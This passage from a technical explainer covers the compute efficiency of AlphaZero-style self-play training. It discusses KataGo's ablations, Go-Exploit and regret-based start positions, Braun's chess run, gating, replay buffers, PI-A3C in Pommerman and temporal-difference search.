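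To measure the gain from mixing search sizes, Wu repeated the first two days of training with every search fixed at 100, 150, 200, 250 or 600 simulations. The mix clearly beat all of these fixed sizes. Without it, the program would have needed about 1.37 times as long to reach the same strength. He also removed KataGo's other main improvements one at a time.

| What Wu removed | Extra training time needed for the same strength |
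|---|---|
| Mix of short and full searches | 1.37 times |
| Minimum number of simulations for moves tried because of noise, taken out of the target afterwards | 1.25 times |
| Layers that give every part of the network information about the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's next move as an extra task | 1.30 times |
| Predicting the score and the final owner of each point | 1.65 times |
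| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 times |

The extra predictions help because a single win or loss gives little information about which part of the board the network misjudged. If the network also has to predict who will own each point at the end of the game, its errors on those points show where it went wrong. It then needs fewer games to learn the same thing, and each game avoided saves hundreds of searches.

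KataGo also began with a small network and switched to larger ones as training went on. Wu's measure of the computation per evaluation grows with the number of layers and the square of their width. By that measure, the first network needed about 1/24 as much computation as the last. KataGo was already at the level of a strong professional when it replaced its second network, after less than two days.

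KataGo finished stronger than ELF OpenGo after 19 days and 1.4 GPU-years, about a fiftieth of ELF's computing. It won 239 of 400 games against ELF, with each side using 1,600 simulations per move. The six factors in the table multiply to only about a ninefold saving. Wu thinks some of the gains are larger than his short test runs showed, and that differences in engineering explain part of the rest. He did not separately test the effect of growing the network during training. Search still took most of the computing, with up to 24 GPUs playing games while one or two trained networks.

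The mix of searches did not work well in Braun's chess program. He gave a quarter of the moves 600 simulations and the rest 150, and the short searches used 42.9% of the simulations without producing any policy targets. Chess games are shorter than Go games, so there were already plenty of game results, and the value output was learning well without more. The mix also left the GPU underused. Once the short searches in a group of 512 games had finished, only about 128 searches were still running, and they filled 86 of the 320 places in a batch. Braun went back to giving every move the same number of simulations, though he does not report how much the mix alone weakened the program.

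Short games may not be the whole explanation, because Trudeau and Bowling (discussed below) found that KataGo's mix of short and full searches helped in Connect Four, where no game can last more than 42 moves. But they compared programs after equal numbers of training steps. If only the fully searched positions count towards a step, their comparison leaves out the computation used by the short searches, which Braun's included.

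### Using old searches again

Stored search results go out of date as the network improves, so MuZero Reanalyse, a version of MuZero, searches positions from earlier games again with the latest network. The new search replaces the policy and value targets.

Searching an old position again takes as many simulations as searching a new one, so reanalysis saves only the work of playing the game. In Go that saving is small, because playing a move takes almost no time, and a new game also provides new positions and a new result. Reanalysis should therefore help most where each real step is slow or the program can take only a limited number of them. MuZero searches with its learned model, so it can search old positions again without using the simulator.

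Trudeau and Bowling (2023) point out in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* that reanalysis never plays on from the old positions, so it does not show what would have happened after a different move. Braun built a form of reanalysis into an early version of his program and dropped it when he redesigned the storage. He never measured whether the network learned more from it than it would have from new games made with the same amount of computing.

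Another option is to reuse search data that someone else has already generated. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes generating games as by far the most computationally demanding part of AlphaZero's method. The team avoided this step by training on stored games from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns the same way as AlphaZero. They took games from an April 2024 run, keeping only those played after the program had stopped getting much stronger. Each game used 600 simulations per move. With their 191-million-parameter network, Leela played more than 100 Elo points better than it did with an older network of about the same size.

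Early experiments suggested that the type of network used to produce the stored searches hardly matters. Networks trained on games from a convolutional network performed almost the same as networks trained on games from a custom-designed one, which makes old data easier to reuse. But training on stored games is ordinary imitation of a fixed expert, because the games don't improve. Further progress requires new searches.

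### Starting games in the middle

AlphaGo Zero starts every training game from an empty board, so Sun and colleagues' guarantee did not cover it. It also chooses moves at random only near the start of each game, so it sees many similar openings and few unusual later positions.

Trudeau and Bowling's program, Go-Exploit, keeps an archive of positions. With a set probability, a game begins from the normal starting position, and otherwise from a position drawn at random from the archive. Play then continues as in AlphaZero. Trudeau and Bowling tried two kinds of archive, one with positions from earlier games and one with positions that had appeared only inside search trees.

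Go-Exploit's games are shorter, so the same number of searched positions includes more finished games and more independent results. In Connect Four, AlphaZero finished 147 games per training step and Go-Exploit more than 323. In 9×9 Go, AlphaZero finished 75 and Go-Exploit more than 147. Like KataGo's mix of search lengths, this eases the shortage of results, but it doesn't shorten any searches. Because the starting positions vary, the program also needs less randomness in its moves, so the results come from stronger play.

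Trudeau and Bowling trained each version 30 times and played the networks against each other. In 9×9 Go, the four versions of Go-Exploit won 75% to 80% of their games against AlphaZero a third of the way through training, and 64% to 67% at the end. In Connect Four, they won 59% to 64% at the end. Go-Exploit also predicted game results more accurately, even in games that began from the normal starting position, where AlphaZero had more practice. Its average squared error in 9×9 Go was between 0.21 and 0.24, compared with 0.29 for AlphaZero.

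The versions that archived positions from search trees ran additional full games just to fill the archive, and a comparison by training steps leaves out that computation. The versions that archived positions from their own training games needed no extra games, and in 9×9 Go they did about as well.

KataGo varies where its games begin by playing the first moves, about 14 on average on a full-size board, directly from the network's probabilities. It also sometimes branches off from a game to try a different move. Wu did this mainly so that KataGo could analyse odd positions from human games, and he expected little effect on learning speed. When Trudeau and Bowling added KataGo's scheme to AlphaZero in Connect Four, it helped slightly, but much less than their own method.

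#### Choosing the positions the program gets wrong

Go-Exploit draws from its archive at random, and the later it is in training, the more of those positions the network already understands. Tsai and colleagues therefore choose positions by how badly the program misjudged them. Their measure, which they call regret, is the average squared difference between the search's values and the final result, from the position to the end of the game:

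regret(sₜ) = average of (Vᵢ − z)² over the rest of the game

Here Vᵢ is the search's value for the move it played at step i, and z is the result. If a program rates its last three moves +0.9, +0.8 and -0.5 and then loses, the squared differences from -1 are 3.61, 3.24 and 0.25. The regret of the first of those positions is their mean, 2.37. Regret is high for a position just before a long run of confident but wrong values, and near zero if the values from that position on were accurate.

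Regret can't be calculated directly for positions inside the search tree because they have no game result, so the network gets two extra outputs. One ranks positions by likely regret and the other estimates how large the regret is. Ranking works better because nearly all positions have a regret close to zero. From each game, the program picks the highest-ranked position and puts it in a small store if its regret is high enough. In the main experiments, the store held 100 positions, and half of all games started from one of them.

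The program chooses each starting position with a probability proportional to its regret raised to the tenth power, which strongly favors the worst positions. A position with a regret of 0.8 is therefore about 18 times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.6. After each new game from a position, the program updates that position's regret, so a position drops out once the network has learned to handle it.

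Tsai and colleagues compared their method with AlphaZero and Go-Exploit on three games, using small networks and 200 simulations per move. Each program trained on the same number of positions.

| Game | Elo lead over AlphaZero | Elo lead over Go-Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 76 | 96 |
| 10×10 Othello | 70 | 50 |
| 11×11 Hex | 84 | 122 |
| Average | 77 | 89 |

By these figures, Go-Exploit led early but finished behind plain AlphaZero in Go and Hex. In matches against outside programs, though, it did slightly better than AlphaZero in all three games. Random restarts clearly speed up early learning, but it is unclear whether they lead to a stronger program in the end.

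The regret method also worked on a network that had almost stopped improving. Tsai and colleagues took a larger 9×9 Go network that already won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network of similar size, and continued training it for about 100 GPU-hours. Its win rate rose to 78.2% with the regret method and 70.2% with ordinary AlphaZero training, and was 69.2% with Go-Exploit.

The extra outputs made each round of training about 25% slower with the small networks, and the comparison by number of positions leaves out this slowdown. With the larger network, the slowdown was only about 3%. The researchers ran each experiment only twice, so the smaller differences between games may be due to chance.

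Regret depends on the results of self-play, so it misses mistakes that neither side punishes. KataGo's mistakes with rings of stones were apparently of this kind.

### Chess on eight GPUs

Braun's chess program combines many of these ideas, and Braun also documented the ones that failed. The program trained from random weights for 2.5 days on one machine with eight consumer graphics cards (RTX 4070 SUPER). Renting the machine cost $43.20. It finished 3.25 million games and stored 209 million searched positions. Braun estimates that this took about 100 billion simulations, assuming an average of 500 new ones per position. Training used 836.6 million examples.

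Braun's program ran about 125 simulations for each training example, compared with about 1,100 for AlphaGo Zero, because it ran fewer simulations per position and trained on each position about four times instead of 1.5. In three short tests, training on each position four, six or eight times gave similar strength, so Braun chose four to keep the data fresh.

Braun estimated the finished network's rating at 3,251, with 100,000 simulations per move, by playing it against Stockfish 13, a strong chess program, limited to a fixed amount of search. At the highest setting, the network won 25 of 100 games, drew 56 and lost 19. The rating depends on someone else's published calibration of Stockfish at those settings, and Braun's margin of error, about 45 points either way, does not include mistakes in that calibration.

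Braun saved some computation by making each simulation faster. He started with a smaller network and switched to a larger one when progress slowed. He also ran most of the network in 8-bit integers, which speeds up evaluation but rounds off the calculations. A finished network converted this way picked the same top move as before in at most about a quarter of positions, so he had to redesign the network and train it with the rounding already in place. The number of simulations per move also rose from 300 to 600 during training, so the weakest networks ran the shortest searches.

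The table lists what he measured for several economies in the search itself.

| Economy | Result | Used in the final run |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic in most of the network | Evaluation 14% faster for the smaller network and 39% faster for the larger | Yes |
| More efficient handover of batches to the GPU | 20.5% more simulations per second | Yes |
| Predicting how much search each position needs | Targets closer to those of a deep search, but play 60–100 Elo weaker | No |
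| Stopping a search when more simulations seemed unlikely to help | 14% fewer simulations, training cycle 3% shorter, no clear change in strength | No |
| Sharing results between different move orders that lead to the same position | Less than 0.2% of evaluations saved, program more than 8% slower | No |
| Remembering evaluations in case a position comes up again | About 1% of evaluations reused, program 0.9% faster without it | No |

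Predicting how much search each position needs looked like the most promising idea, but it failed even though the system produced targets closer to those of a very deep search for about the same amount of computing. It did this partly by giving more than a third of the positions only about 36% of the normal number of simulations. Braun suggests that the targets for those positions were accurate but close to what the network already predicted, so the network learned little from them.

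Stopping searches early saved simulations but hardly any time, because the program played games while the network trained, and training was seldom held up by the searches that were cut short. Sharing results between move orders that led to the same arrangement of pieces failed because two such chess positions can still differ in castling rights or in how often they have occurred. Once the program took these details into account, very few positions were identical.

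One attempt to save computation seriously harmed the network's training. In an earlier version, Braun gave long endgames shorter searches and left them out of the training data so that they wouldn't crowd out other positions. The network then had little practice at finishing games it was winning. At the worst point, between 27% and 32% of games reached the maximum length without a result, and the program labelled them with the value from a short search. More than a third of new training positions had such a label, which made the network worse at finishing games, so even more games ran too long. The problem went away after Braun restored the endgames to the training data, ran a full search at the cut-off point and changed several other settings at the same time.

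Braun tested many of these choices in single short runs, so his results are better evidence about his program than about the methods in general. He also did not measure how much each idea he kept added to the final strength, including restarts, which began about half of the games. The $43.20 covers only the final run, not the experiments that led to it.

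## Alternating phases and overlapping phases

Braun's program kept playing games while its network trained, whereas the simplest form of Expert Iteration alternates between the two. The steps are the same in both, but the timing determines how soon a better network guides the search and how much old data the network learns from.

### Batch and online Expert Iteration

In the Hex experiment against REINFORCE, Anthony and colleagues ran their method on three schedules. The batch schedule had three rounds. In each round, the expert labelled 243,000 positions, and a new network started from random weights and trained only on those positions.

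This wastes a lot of searching. At 10,000 simulations per position, a round takes 2.4 billion simulations, and the program throws the results away after training one network on them. The expert also stays the same for the whole round. A tenth of the labels might be enough to train a better apprentice, but the expert produces the rest at its old strength.

The online schedules keep earlier positions, so each round needs fewer new ones. Keeping everything has a cost, though. If every round adds 24,300 positions, the tenth network trains on 243,000 and the hundredth on 2.43 million, and training eventually takes longer than searching. Anthony and colleagues tried two ways around this:

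- A buffer. Each round adds 24,300 positions, and the network trains on the latest 243,000. Each position helps to train ten networks in a row, and the expert improves ten times for the searching that the batch schedule spends on one improvement.
- A growing data set. The program keeps every position, and each round makes the data set 10% larger. The rounds get longer as the data set grows, so the balance between training and searching stays the same.

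Both online schedules clearly beat the batch schedule for the same number of network evaluations, and the growing data set did slightly better than the buffer. Anthony and colleagues had expected the online schedules to do better because, with short rounds, the apprentice learns from the expert's moves sooner, the expert improves sooner, and better labels enter the data sooner.

The outdated labels in the older data seem to have done little harm, since the schedule that kept every label did at least as well as the one that dropped the oldest. Keeping every label also diluted the outdated ones, because after 15 rounds of 10% growth the data from the start make up only about a quarter of the total.

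Expert Iteration does not require its phases to alternate strictly. For the longer run that went on to beat MoHex, Anthony and colleagues used an asynchronous version spread over many machines.

### What overlapped in AlphaGo Zero

According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero ran self-play, training and evaluation asynchronously in parallel. Descriptions of the program often make it sound sequential. Plaat, for example, describes a loop in which search produces examples, the examples train a network, and the new network goes into "a further self-play iteration". That is a fair account of the logic but not of the timing. The paper by Silver and colleagues can itself be misread as describing sequential phases, because it numbers the iterations and assigns 25,000 games to each.

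Training used 64 GPU workers. In the three-day run, the learner saved a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, about every six minutes, and the players finished about 7,000 games between checkpoints.

Promotion was the only part that happened in steps, because the players did not switch to a checkpoint until it had passed the evaluator's 400-game test. This test, a form of gating, controlled only which network produced the data. When a checkpoint failed, the learner kept training from the same weights.

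A strict gate makes the training data lag behind the learner. A checkpoint 5 Elo points stronger than the current player passes about 4% of the time, and one 25 points stronger passes about 27% of the time. If each checkpoint is 5 points stronger than the one before, it takes about five checkpoints, or half an hour, before it is more likely than not that one has passed. Until one does, the learner trains on games played by a network weaker than itself.

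AlphaZero dropped the test and kept a single network, which it updated continually, always using the latest weights for self-play. The settings were the same for all three games: 700,000 training steps with 4,096 positions each, 800 simulations per move, and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) that started at 0.2 and was divided by 10 three times.

| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Time per search | Overtook |
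|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 40 ms | Stockfish, after 4 hours |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 80 ms | Elmo, in under 2 hours |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 200 ms | AlphaGo Lee, after 8 hours |

The fully trained AlphaZero beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40, a lead of about 70 Elo points. If the two were equally strong, AlphaZero would do at least that well only about 3% of the time. The result shows that the loop can reach that level without a gate, but it does not measure the effect of gating, because AlphaZero also played more than four times as many training games, used half as many simulations per move, trained on batches twice as large, and no longer used the symmetries of the Go board.

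### Gating in later programs

Some later projects used a gate and others did not. *SAI* (2019) describes a program for 9×9 Go modelled on Leela Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero that had a gate. SAI's first run had no gate, and after 2,000 self-play games the newly trained network replaced the previous one without a test. Learning was fast and stable, except possibly for the first three or four networks. A second run tried a weaker form of gating, in which each round of training produced ten candidates, all ten played the previous network, and the one with the best result replaced it.

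*Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) kept the original rule that a new network must win at least 55% of 400 test games, and also used 2,000 self-play games per cycle. The network trained to win by as many points as possible, but the test games counted only wins, so there the gate had the added effect of rejecting networks that had learned to score well but not to win.

KataGo uses a light test, or gate, to decide whether a new network replaces the current one. Every million or so training examples, the program averages its recent sets of weights into a candidate, which must win at least 100 of 200 games against the current network at 300 or 400 simulations per move. Wu assigned two GPUs to these tests, out of at most 28. An equally strong candidate passes about half the time, one that is 35 Elo points stronger passes more than nine times in ten, and one that is 35 points weaker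 passes about one time in eleven. A candidate 100 points weaker has almost no chance. The gate therefore hardly slows progress but stops a network that has gone badly wrong.

Braun does not gate routine updates, but he learned to use matches when the program switched to a larger network. At first the program switched when the larger network's training loss was low enough, as KataGo had done. But the larger network had received extra training to catch up, so it had made more passes over the same stored positions than the network in use. This lowered its loss without making it play as well, and the program switched to a network about 270 Elo points weaker. The larger network now has to score at least 48% in two matches in a row.

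Without a gate, a fault in the software can also reach self-play unnoticed. After each block of training, Braun's program loads the new weights into a fast engine for the players. In one version, the engine reported that the weights had loaded successfully, but its move probabilities were very different from the network's. The program now compares the two sets of predictions before the players use a new engine. The players get new weights every 500 training steps. Braun had tried every 100, but saving, converting and checking the network took too much time.

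These projects are evidence that a gate is optional. They are weaker evidence of its benefits and drawbacks, because they differ in so many other ways.

### How many old positions to keep

In an overlapping scheme, the learner draws its examples from a replay buffer that always holds positions of different ages. The old positions have outdated targets and come from games that the current network would no longer play. But they are also varied, and a small buffer of fresh games may contain too few independent results to learn from.

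A good buffer size depends on how fast the network is changing. SAI trained on the 8,000 to 40,000 games played by its last 4 to 20 networks. It used fewer games when the networks were changing quickly, so that the buffer would not contain contradictory examples. AlphaGo Zero used a fixed window of 500,000 games, about a tenth of the games in its three-day run. It learned smoothly, without the swings and forgetting that some earlier work on self-play had led researchers to expect.

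KataGo's window grows with the run. If N is the number of positions generated so far, the window holds

window = c · (1 + β · [(N / c)^α − 1] / α)

positions, with c = 250,000, α = 0.75 and β = 0.4. When the program has generated 250,000 positions, the window holds all of them. At one million it holds about 490,000, and at ten million about 2.2 million. By the end of the run, with 241 million generated, it held about 22 million, or 9%. The beginner's games drop out early, while the slower changes of late training leave old positions useful for longer. Tseng and colleagues used a later default with an exponent of 0.65. At 241 million positions, that rule would give a window of only about 13 million.

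Braun raised the buffer's limit in steps from 600,000 positions to 20 million. At the end, the buffer held 16 million positions, and those the learner drew were about two hours old on average.

The sizes of these windows differ much more when counted in positions than in games. KataGo stores about 57 positions per game and Braun's program about 64, so their final windows held roughly 380,000 and 250,000 games, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 500,000. The similarity may be a coincidence, but the number of games matters because each game gives one independent result.

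In one of Wu's experiments, the window was too small. When he replaced KataGo's mix of short and full searches with 600 simulations for every move, the network overfitted badly, and he had to double the window for that test. This was probably because the program now stored every position instead of a quarter of them, so the same window held about a quarter as many games. Doubling it may not have been enough. Strength jumped when the program switched to a larger network, and Wu suspects that the smaller network had never fully recovered from the early overfitting.

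Tseng and colleagues had the same problem when they continued training from an existing KataGo network. A new run starts with a small window, which would have caused overfitting, so they first filled the buffer with the data that had trained the original network. If they had only enlarged the window, they would have had to generate enough new games to fill it before training could start.

### Which stored positions to learn from

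AlphaGo Zero draws positions from its buffer with equal probability. *Manipulating the Distributions of Experience used for Self-Play Learning in Expert Iteration* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2020) tests alternatives on 14 board games.

The simplest method was to give positions from longer games less weight. A 100-move game adds five times as many positions to the buffer as a 20-move game, although each game has only one result. Soemers and colleagues multiplied each position's loss by the average game length divided by the length of its own game. If the average is 50 moves, a position from the 100-move game has a weight of 0.5 and one from the 20-move game has a weight of 2.5. Every game then has the same total weight, as in Anthony and colleagues' one-position-per-game data, but without discarding any positions.

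The other approach was prioritised replay, which draws a position more often if the network disagrees with the search. A position's priority is the sum of the absolute differences between the network's and the search's move probabilities. In the three-move example from the section on AlphaGo Zero, the network gave 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the search gave 0.25, 0.75 and 0, so the priority is 0.35 + 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.90. After more training, the network might give 0.3, 0.65 and 0.05, for a priority of 0.20. The sampler uses the square root of the priority, so it draws the position about 2.1 times as often before this training as after it. A correction then partly cancels this effect by giving frequently drawn positions less weight.

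Soemers and colleagues compared the resulting players with a ranking method from evolutionary game theory, which gives more credit for doing well against strong opponents than for easily beating weak ones. Players trained with weighting by game length took 9 of the 28 top places (one for each side in each game), those trained with plain Expert Iteration took 3, and those trained with prioritised replay took 2. The researchers also tried steering self-play towards positions where the network and the search disagreed, but on average this made the players worse.

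The advantage was largest early in training. After 51 training games, the program with all three changes won 60% to 85% of its matches against plain Expert Iteration in five of the 14 games tested. After 200 training games, the average advantage was small, and plain Expert Iteration was well ahead in two of the games tested. The experiment was also small, so it is weak evidence about large neural networks. Its policies were simple functions of local board patterns, its buffers held 2,500 positions, and an untrained search program took 4 of the 28 top places.

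Braun's program uses a stronger preference and no correction. It draws 70% of its examples with a probability that rises with the disagreement between network and search, up to a limit, and the other 30% uniformly. The uniform draws matter because a large disagreement can also come from a noisy search or an outdated target. Braun did not test how much the preference helps.

KataGo does something similar earlier, when it stores positions. It plays lost games to the end instead of resigning, but once the losing side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5% for five turns, it stores fewer of the positions. At an estimate of 1%, it stores 28% of them, and it never stores less than 10%. The network still trains on some one-sided endings, which Braun's early version had left out with bad results.

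### Keeping the learner and the players in step

An alternating scheme fixes how much data the network trains on in each round. In an overlapping scheme, the learner and the players each run at their own speed, so the ratio of training steps to new positions can be too high or too low. If the learner runs too fast, it keeps drawing the same positions and starts to memorise them. If it runs too slowly, positions leave the buffer before it has used them.

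AlphaGo Zero trained on each position about 1.5 times on average. With random draws, that means the learner never used about 23% of the positions. For AlphaZero's Go run the average was about 0.7, if games lasted 200 moves, so the learner never used about half. The searches at unused positions still chose moves in games, but the network never trained on their policy targets. DeepMind had enough hardware to accept this. KataGo trained on 954 million examples from 241 million positions, or about four per position, and at that rate only about 2% go unused.

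Braun fixes the ratio in advance at four training examples for each new position in the buffer. Training runs in blocks of 500 steps with 2,048 examples per step. Each block therefore uses 1,024,000 examples and needs 256,000 new positions. If the players have not yet produced them, the learner waits.

The players and the learner share the same eight GPUs, so running both at once slows each of them down. It still pays, because a search spends part of its time on the CPU and leaves room on the GPU for training. Braun measured how many of the 32 player processes should keep running during a training block:

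| Players running during training | Training examples per second | Simulations per second during training | Estimated time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21,500 | 506,000 | 117 seconds |
| 16 | 17,100 | 606,000 | 113 seconds |
| 32 | 9,200 | 742,000 | 111 seconds |

Braun chose to run 16 of the 32 players during training. A block of training then takes about 60 seconds, and the learner waits about 53 seconds more for the rest of its positions. With all 32 running, the learner never waits, but training takes almost twice as long, so the whole cycle is only two seconds shorter.

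The same measurements allow a rough comparison with strict alternation. With every player paused, a block of training would take about 40 seconds. The players would then need about 104 seconds for 256,000 searches of 300 simulations each, the number used at the start of the run. Each cycle would take about 145 seconds, so overlapping the two phases saves about a fifth of the time.

Searching takes up more of each cycle as training goes on. Over the whole run, a cycle took about four and a half minutes on average, because the searches grew to 600 simulations and the network became larger. Braun warns that a setting measured at the start of a run may not suit its later stages.

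## Search and learning at the same moment

Late in Braun's run, the positions the learner drew from the buffer were about two hours old on average. A simultaneous scheme uses each search result almost immediately, whether the search runs beside the learner or the learning happens inside the search.

Kartal and colleagues ran the search in parallel with the learner because their game was slow to simulate. They argue that in Expert Iteration the network must wait for a set of expert moves, which can make training too slow when the simulator is slow. In their game, a search of 10,000 rollouts, the size Guo and colleagues used on Atari, would take hours.

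### A game that punishes exploration

The game is Pommerman, a research version of the video game Bomberman. At each step a player can move in one of four directions, stay put or place a bomb. A bomb explodes ten steps later and kills any player within reach, including the one who placed it. In the two-player version, the game ends when a player dies or after 800 steps. The program receives a reward only at the end, +1 for a win and -1 for a loss or a draw.

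In *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS*, Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019) calculated how often a player that places a bomb and then moves at random is killed by that bomb. On a typical starting board, this happens 38% to 46% of the time, depending on the corner the player starts in. If the risk is 40% per bomb, a player survives five bombs about 8% of the time. In the worst case, a player at the end of a narrow corridor must make nine correct moves in a row, and only one of the 5⁹ (about two million) possible sequences is safe.

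A program that learns by trial and error therefore tends to stop placing bombs. This keeps it alive, but bombs are its only way to attack. The rewards can also mislead it, because opponents often blow themselves up and the program then gets +1 for whatever it was doing. In their 2018 work, Kartal and colleagues also tried DQN, the Atari learning program, and it learned nothing useful beyond not placing bombs.

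### Many workers and one network

They started from A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2016. It is model-free, meaning it learns from the results of its own moves and never uses the rules to look ahead.

A3C runs many workers in parallel, one on each CPU core. Each worker plays its own game with its own copy of the network, which has a policy output (the actor) and a value output (the critic). After a fixed number of moves, or when the game ends, the worker calculates how the weights should change. It sends the change to a shared network, copies the latest shared weights, and keeps playing without waiting for the other workers. A3C has no replay buffer, so it trains on each move once.

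The size of a change depends on the advantage, which measures how much better things went than the network expected:

A = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹·rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ·V(sₜ₊ₙ) − V(sₜ)

Here r is the reward at each step, V is the network's value estimate, n is the number of steps the worker looks back over, and the discount factor γ is 0.999. The worker then changes the policy weights in proportion to A · ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ). Suppose the network rates a position at -0.2 and, 20 steps later with no reward in between, rates the new position at +0.3. The advantage A is 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.49, so the move becomes more probable. REINFORCE gives every move of a won game the same weight, whereas A3C makes a move more probable only if the position turned out better than the network had estimated.

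The value output trains on the same difference. A small bonus for spreading probability over several moves discourages the policy from settling too early.

### Giving one worker a search

Kartal and colleagues built PI-A3C (planner imitation with A3C) on top of A3C. *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor, 2019) describes it in the most detail. One or more of the workers become demonstrators. From each position, a demonstrator runs a plain MCTS and plays the most-visited move. The demonstrator's own copy of the network computes its probability for that move.

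The search is small, with 75 or 150 truncated rollouts per move and a maximum tree depth of 25.

The demonstrator adds an imitation term to the ordinary A3C loss:

Imitation loss = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ)

N is the length of the game and aᵢ is the move that the search chose at step i. The loss is the chosen-move loss from Expert Iteration, averaged over a game. Kartal and colleagues gave the imitation loss the same weight as the A3C loss and did not tune that weight.

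The other workers choose their own moves without searching. They benefit from the search when they copy the shared weights, which the demonstrator's updates have changed. The method uses each search once and then discards it. Kartal and colleagues call PI-A3C on-policy, meaning that it learns from the current policy's own games. This is not strictly true of the demonstrator, because its moves come from the search.

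### The Pommerman experiments

The experiments used two players on an 8×8 board, with new walls and starting corners in every game. Each method trained on 24 CPU cores, in three runs with different random seeds. Training lasted 12 hours against an opponent that never moved, and three days against the rule-based program supplied with the game, which collects power-ups, dodges blasts and places bombs near its opponent. The learning curves include only the ordinary workers' rewards, so the demonstrator's games do not inflate them.

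PI-A3C learned faster than A3C against both opponents, and against the rule-based program it also reached a better policy. Every method ran on the same cores for the same time, so the comparison includes the computation that search requires.

The search on its own was a mediocre player. With 75 rollouts per move, it played 200 games against the stationary opponent, winning 88, drawing 108 and losing 4 by blowing itself up, for an average reward of -0.12. A3C and PI-A3C both did better. The network could surpass the search because it learned from rewards as well as from imitation. The search seldom killed itself, so the network could learn from it how to survive near a bomb, and it learned from the rewards how to win.

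Against the rule-based program, the search averaged -0.23 and A3C averaged -0.27. PI-A3C beat both.

### Why more lessons beat better ones

Against both opponents, the network learned faster from the demonstrator with 75 rollouts than from the one with 150. Kartal and colleagues suggest that the slower search plays fewer moves in the same time, so the network gets fewer demonstrations early on, when the ordinary workers most need to learn not to kill themselves.

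Their measurements of the search fit this explanation. Doubling the rollouts roughly halves the number of moves a demonstrator can play in an hour, and it raised the search's average reward from -0.12 to -0.08 against the stationary opponent and from -0.23 to -0.20 against the rule-based one. Turning a draw or a loss into a win adds 2 to a game's reward, so a gain of 0.04 means about two more wins in 100 games. Chance alone typically shifts an average over 200 games by about 0.07, so it is unclear whether the longer search played better.

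They also varied the number of demonstrators, with 150 rollouts each. Going from one to three helped slightly, and from three to six added almost nothing. Each demonstrator replaces an ordinary worker, so with six, only 18 of the 24 workers learn from their own play. Three demonstrators with 150 rollouts did about as well as one with 75, which again suggests that the number of early lessons matters.

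KataGo's policy, by contrast, learned best from long searches, because a short search adds little to the network's own prior. PI-A3C's search does not use the network, and even a short one can find which moves lead to death within ten steps, which an untrained network cannot predict.

The shorter search's only advantage may be faster learning. In the 2018 experiments against the rule-based program, the network with the 150-rollout demonstrator learned more slowly but ended with a similar or slightly better policy. Each method had only three runs, so small differences at the end of training are weak evidence.

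### The missing comparison with Expert Iteration

In the main version of PI-A3C, the search never uses the network, so it does not get stronger during training as the search in Expert Iteration does. To play better than the search, the network has to learn from the rewards.

One variant uses the network to play the rollouts, choosing moves from the policy output instead of at random. It learned faster on average, but its results varied more. Its search still does not use the value output, and the network's probabilities do not guide the choice of moves inside the tree.

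Kartal and colleagues compared PI-A3C only with A3C and plain MCTS. They never ran Expert Iteration on Pommerman, so they did not test their claim that collecting expert moves in sequence is too slow. The estimate of hours applies to searches of 10,000 rollouts, but Expert Iteration could also use 75 rollouts. An overlapping scheme would also remove most of the waiting. A fair test would give each method the same 24 cores and let each choose its own search length.

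In the 2018 paper, Kartal and colleagues also tested an addition to A3C that needs no search, an extra output that predicts how close the game is to its end. The target at step i of a game with N steps is i/N, so it is 0.75 at step 150 of 200. A3C learned faster with this output and reached a better policy. The best results came from using the extra output and the demonstrator together. A3C normally gets one reward per game, and both additions give it something to learn from at every step.

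Later work on Pommerman is closer to the AlphaZero design. *Know your Enemy* (2023) notes that model-free programs had done worse than planning programs in this game, and tests MCTS with learned networks and models of the opponents.

### Learning values during the search

Plain MCTS already learns something as it runs. Each simulation updates a table of average results, with one entry for each position in the tree. Silver, Sutton and Müller (2012), in *Temporal-difference search in computer Go*, point out two weaknesses of this table. A result changes the values only of positions on its own path, even if thousands of others are nearly identical. The results are also noisy, because each one depends on every move until the end of a simulated game. (Silver later led the work on AlphaGo.)

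Their method, temporal-difference search, replaces the table with a set of weights. They tested it on 9×9 Go in a program called RLGO. Its weights belong to small patterns of black, white and empty points, in squares from 1×1 to 3×3 at every place on the board. There are nearly a million patterns, and about 200 are present in any one position. The program adds the weights of those present and converts the sum into a probability that Black wins, V(s).

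The search plays simulated games against itself from the current position. Both sides usually pick the move with the best value, and one time in ten they pick at random. After each move the program changes the weights θ:

θ ← θ + α · [V(sₜ₊₂) − V(sₜ)] · φ(sₜ) / ‖φ(sₜ)‖²

φ(s) is a list with a 1 for each pattern present and a 0 for the rest, so ‖φ(s)‖² is the number of patterns present. The difference in brackets is the temporal difference, the gap between an estimate and a later one. The program compares positions two moves apart so that the same player is to move in both.

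Suppose V was 0.5 and two moves later it is 0.6, with α = 0.1 and 200 patterns present. Each pattern's weight rises by 0.1 × 0.1 / 200 = 0.00005. This tiny change raises the value of every position that contains any of these patterns, including positions the search has not reached.

With random rollouts, plain MCTS was clearly weaker than temporal-difference search at the same number of simulations. Both programs improved when they used a hand-written rollout policy from the Go program Fuego, which temporal-difference search switched to after the first six moves of each simulation. Temporal-difference search was still stronger, but the difference was no longer significant beyond 2,000 simulations per move.

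When the program learned the weights of its patterns from self-play before the game and played without searching, its rating was about 1,200. When it learned them during the game, from 10,000 simulations per move, its rating was almost 1,700, even without the 3×3 patterns. A pattern that is bad in general may be good in one particular position, and the program can learn this during the search. The weights also go out of date quickly. When the program chose its moves with weights from a search six moves earlier, its rating fell back to about 1,200.

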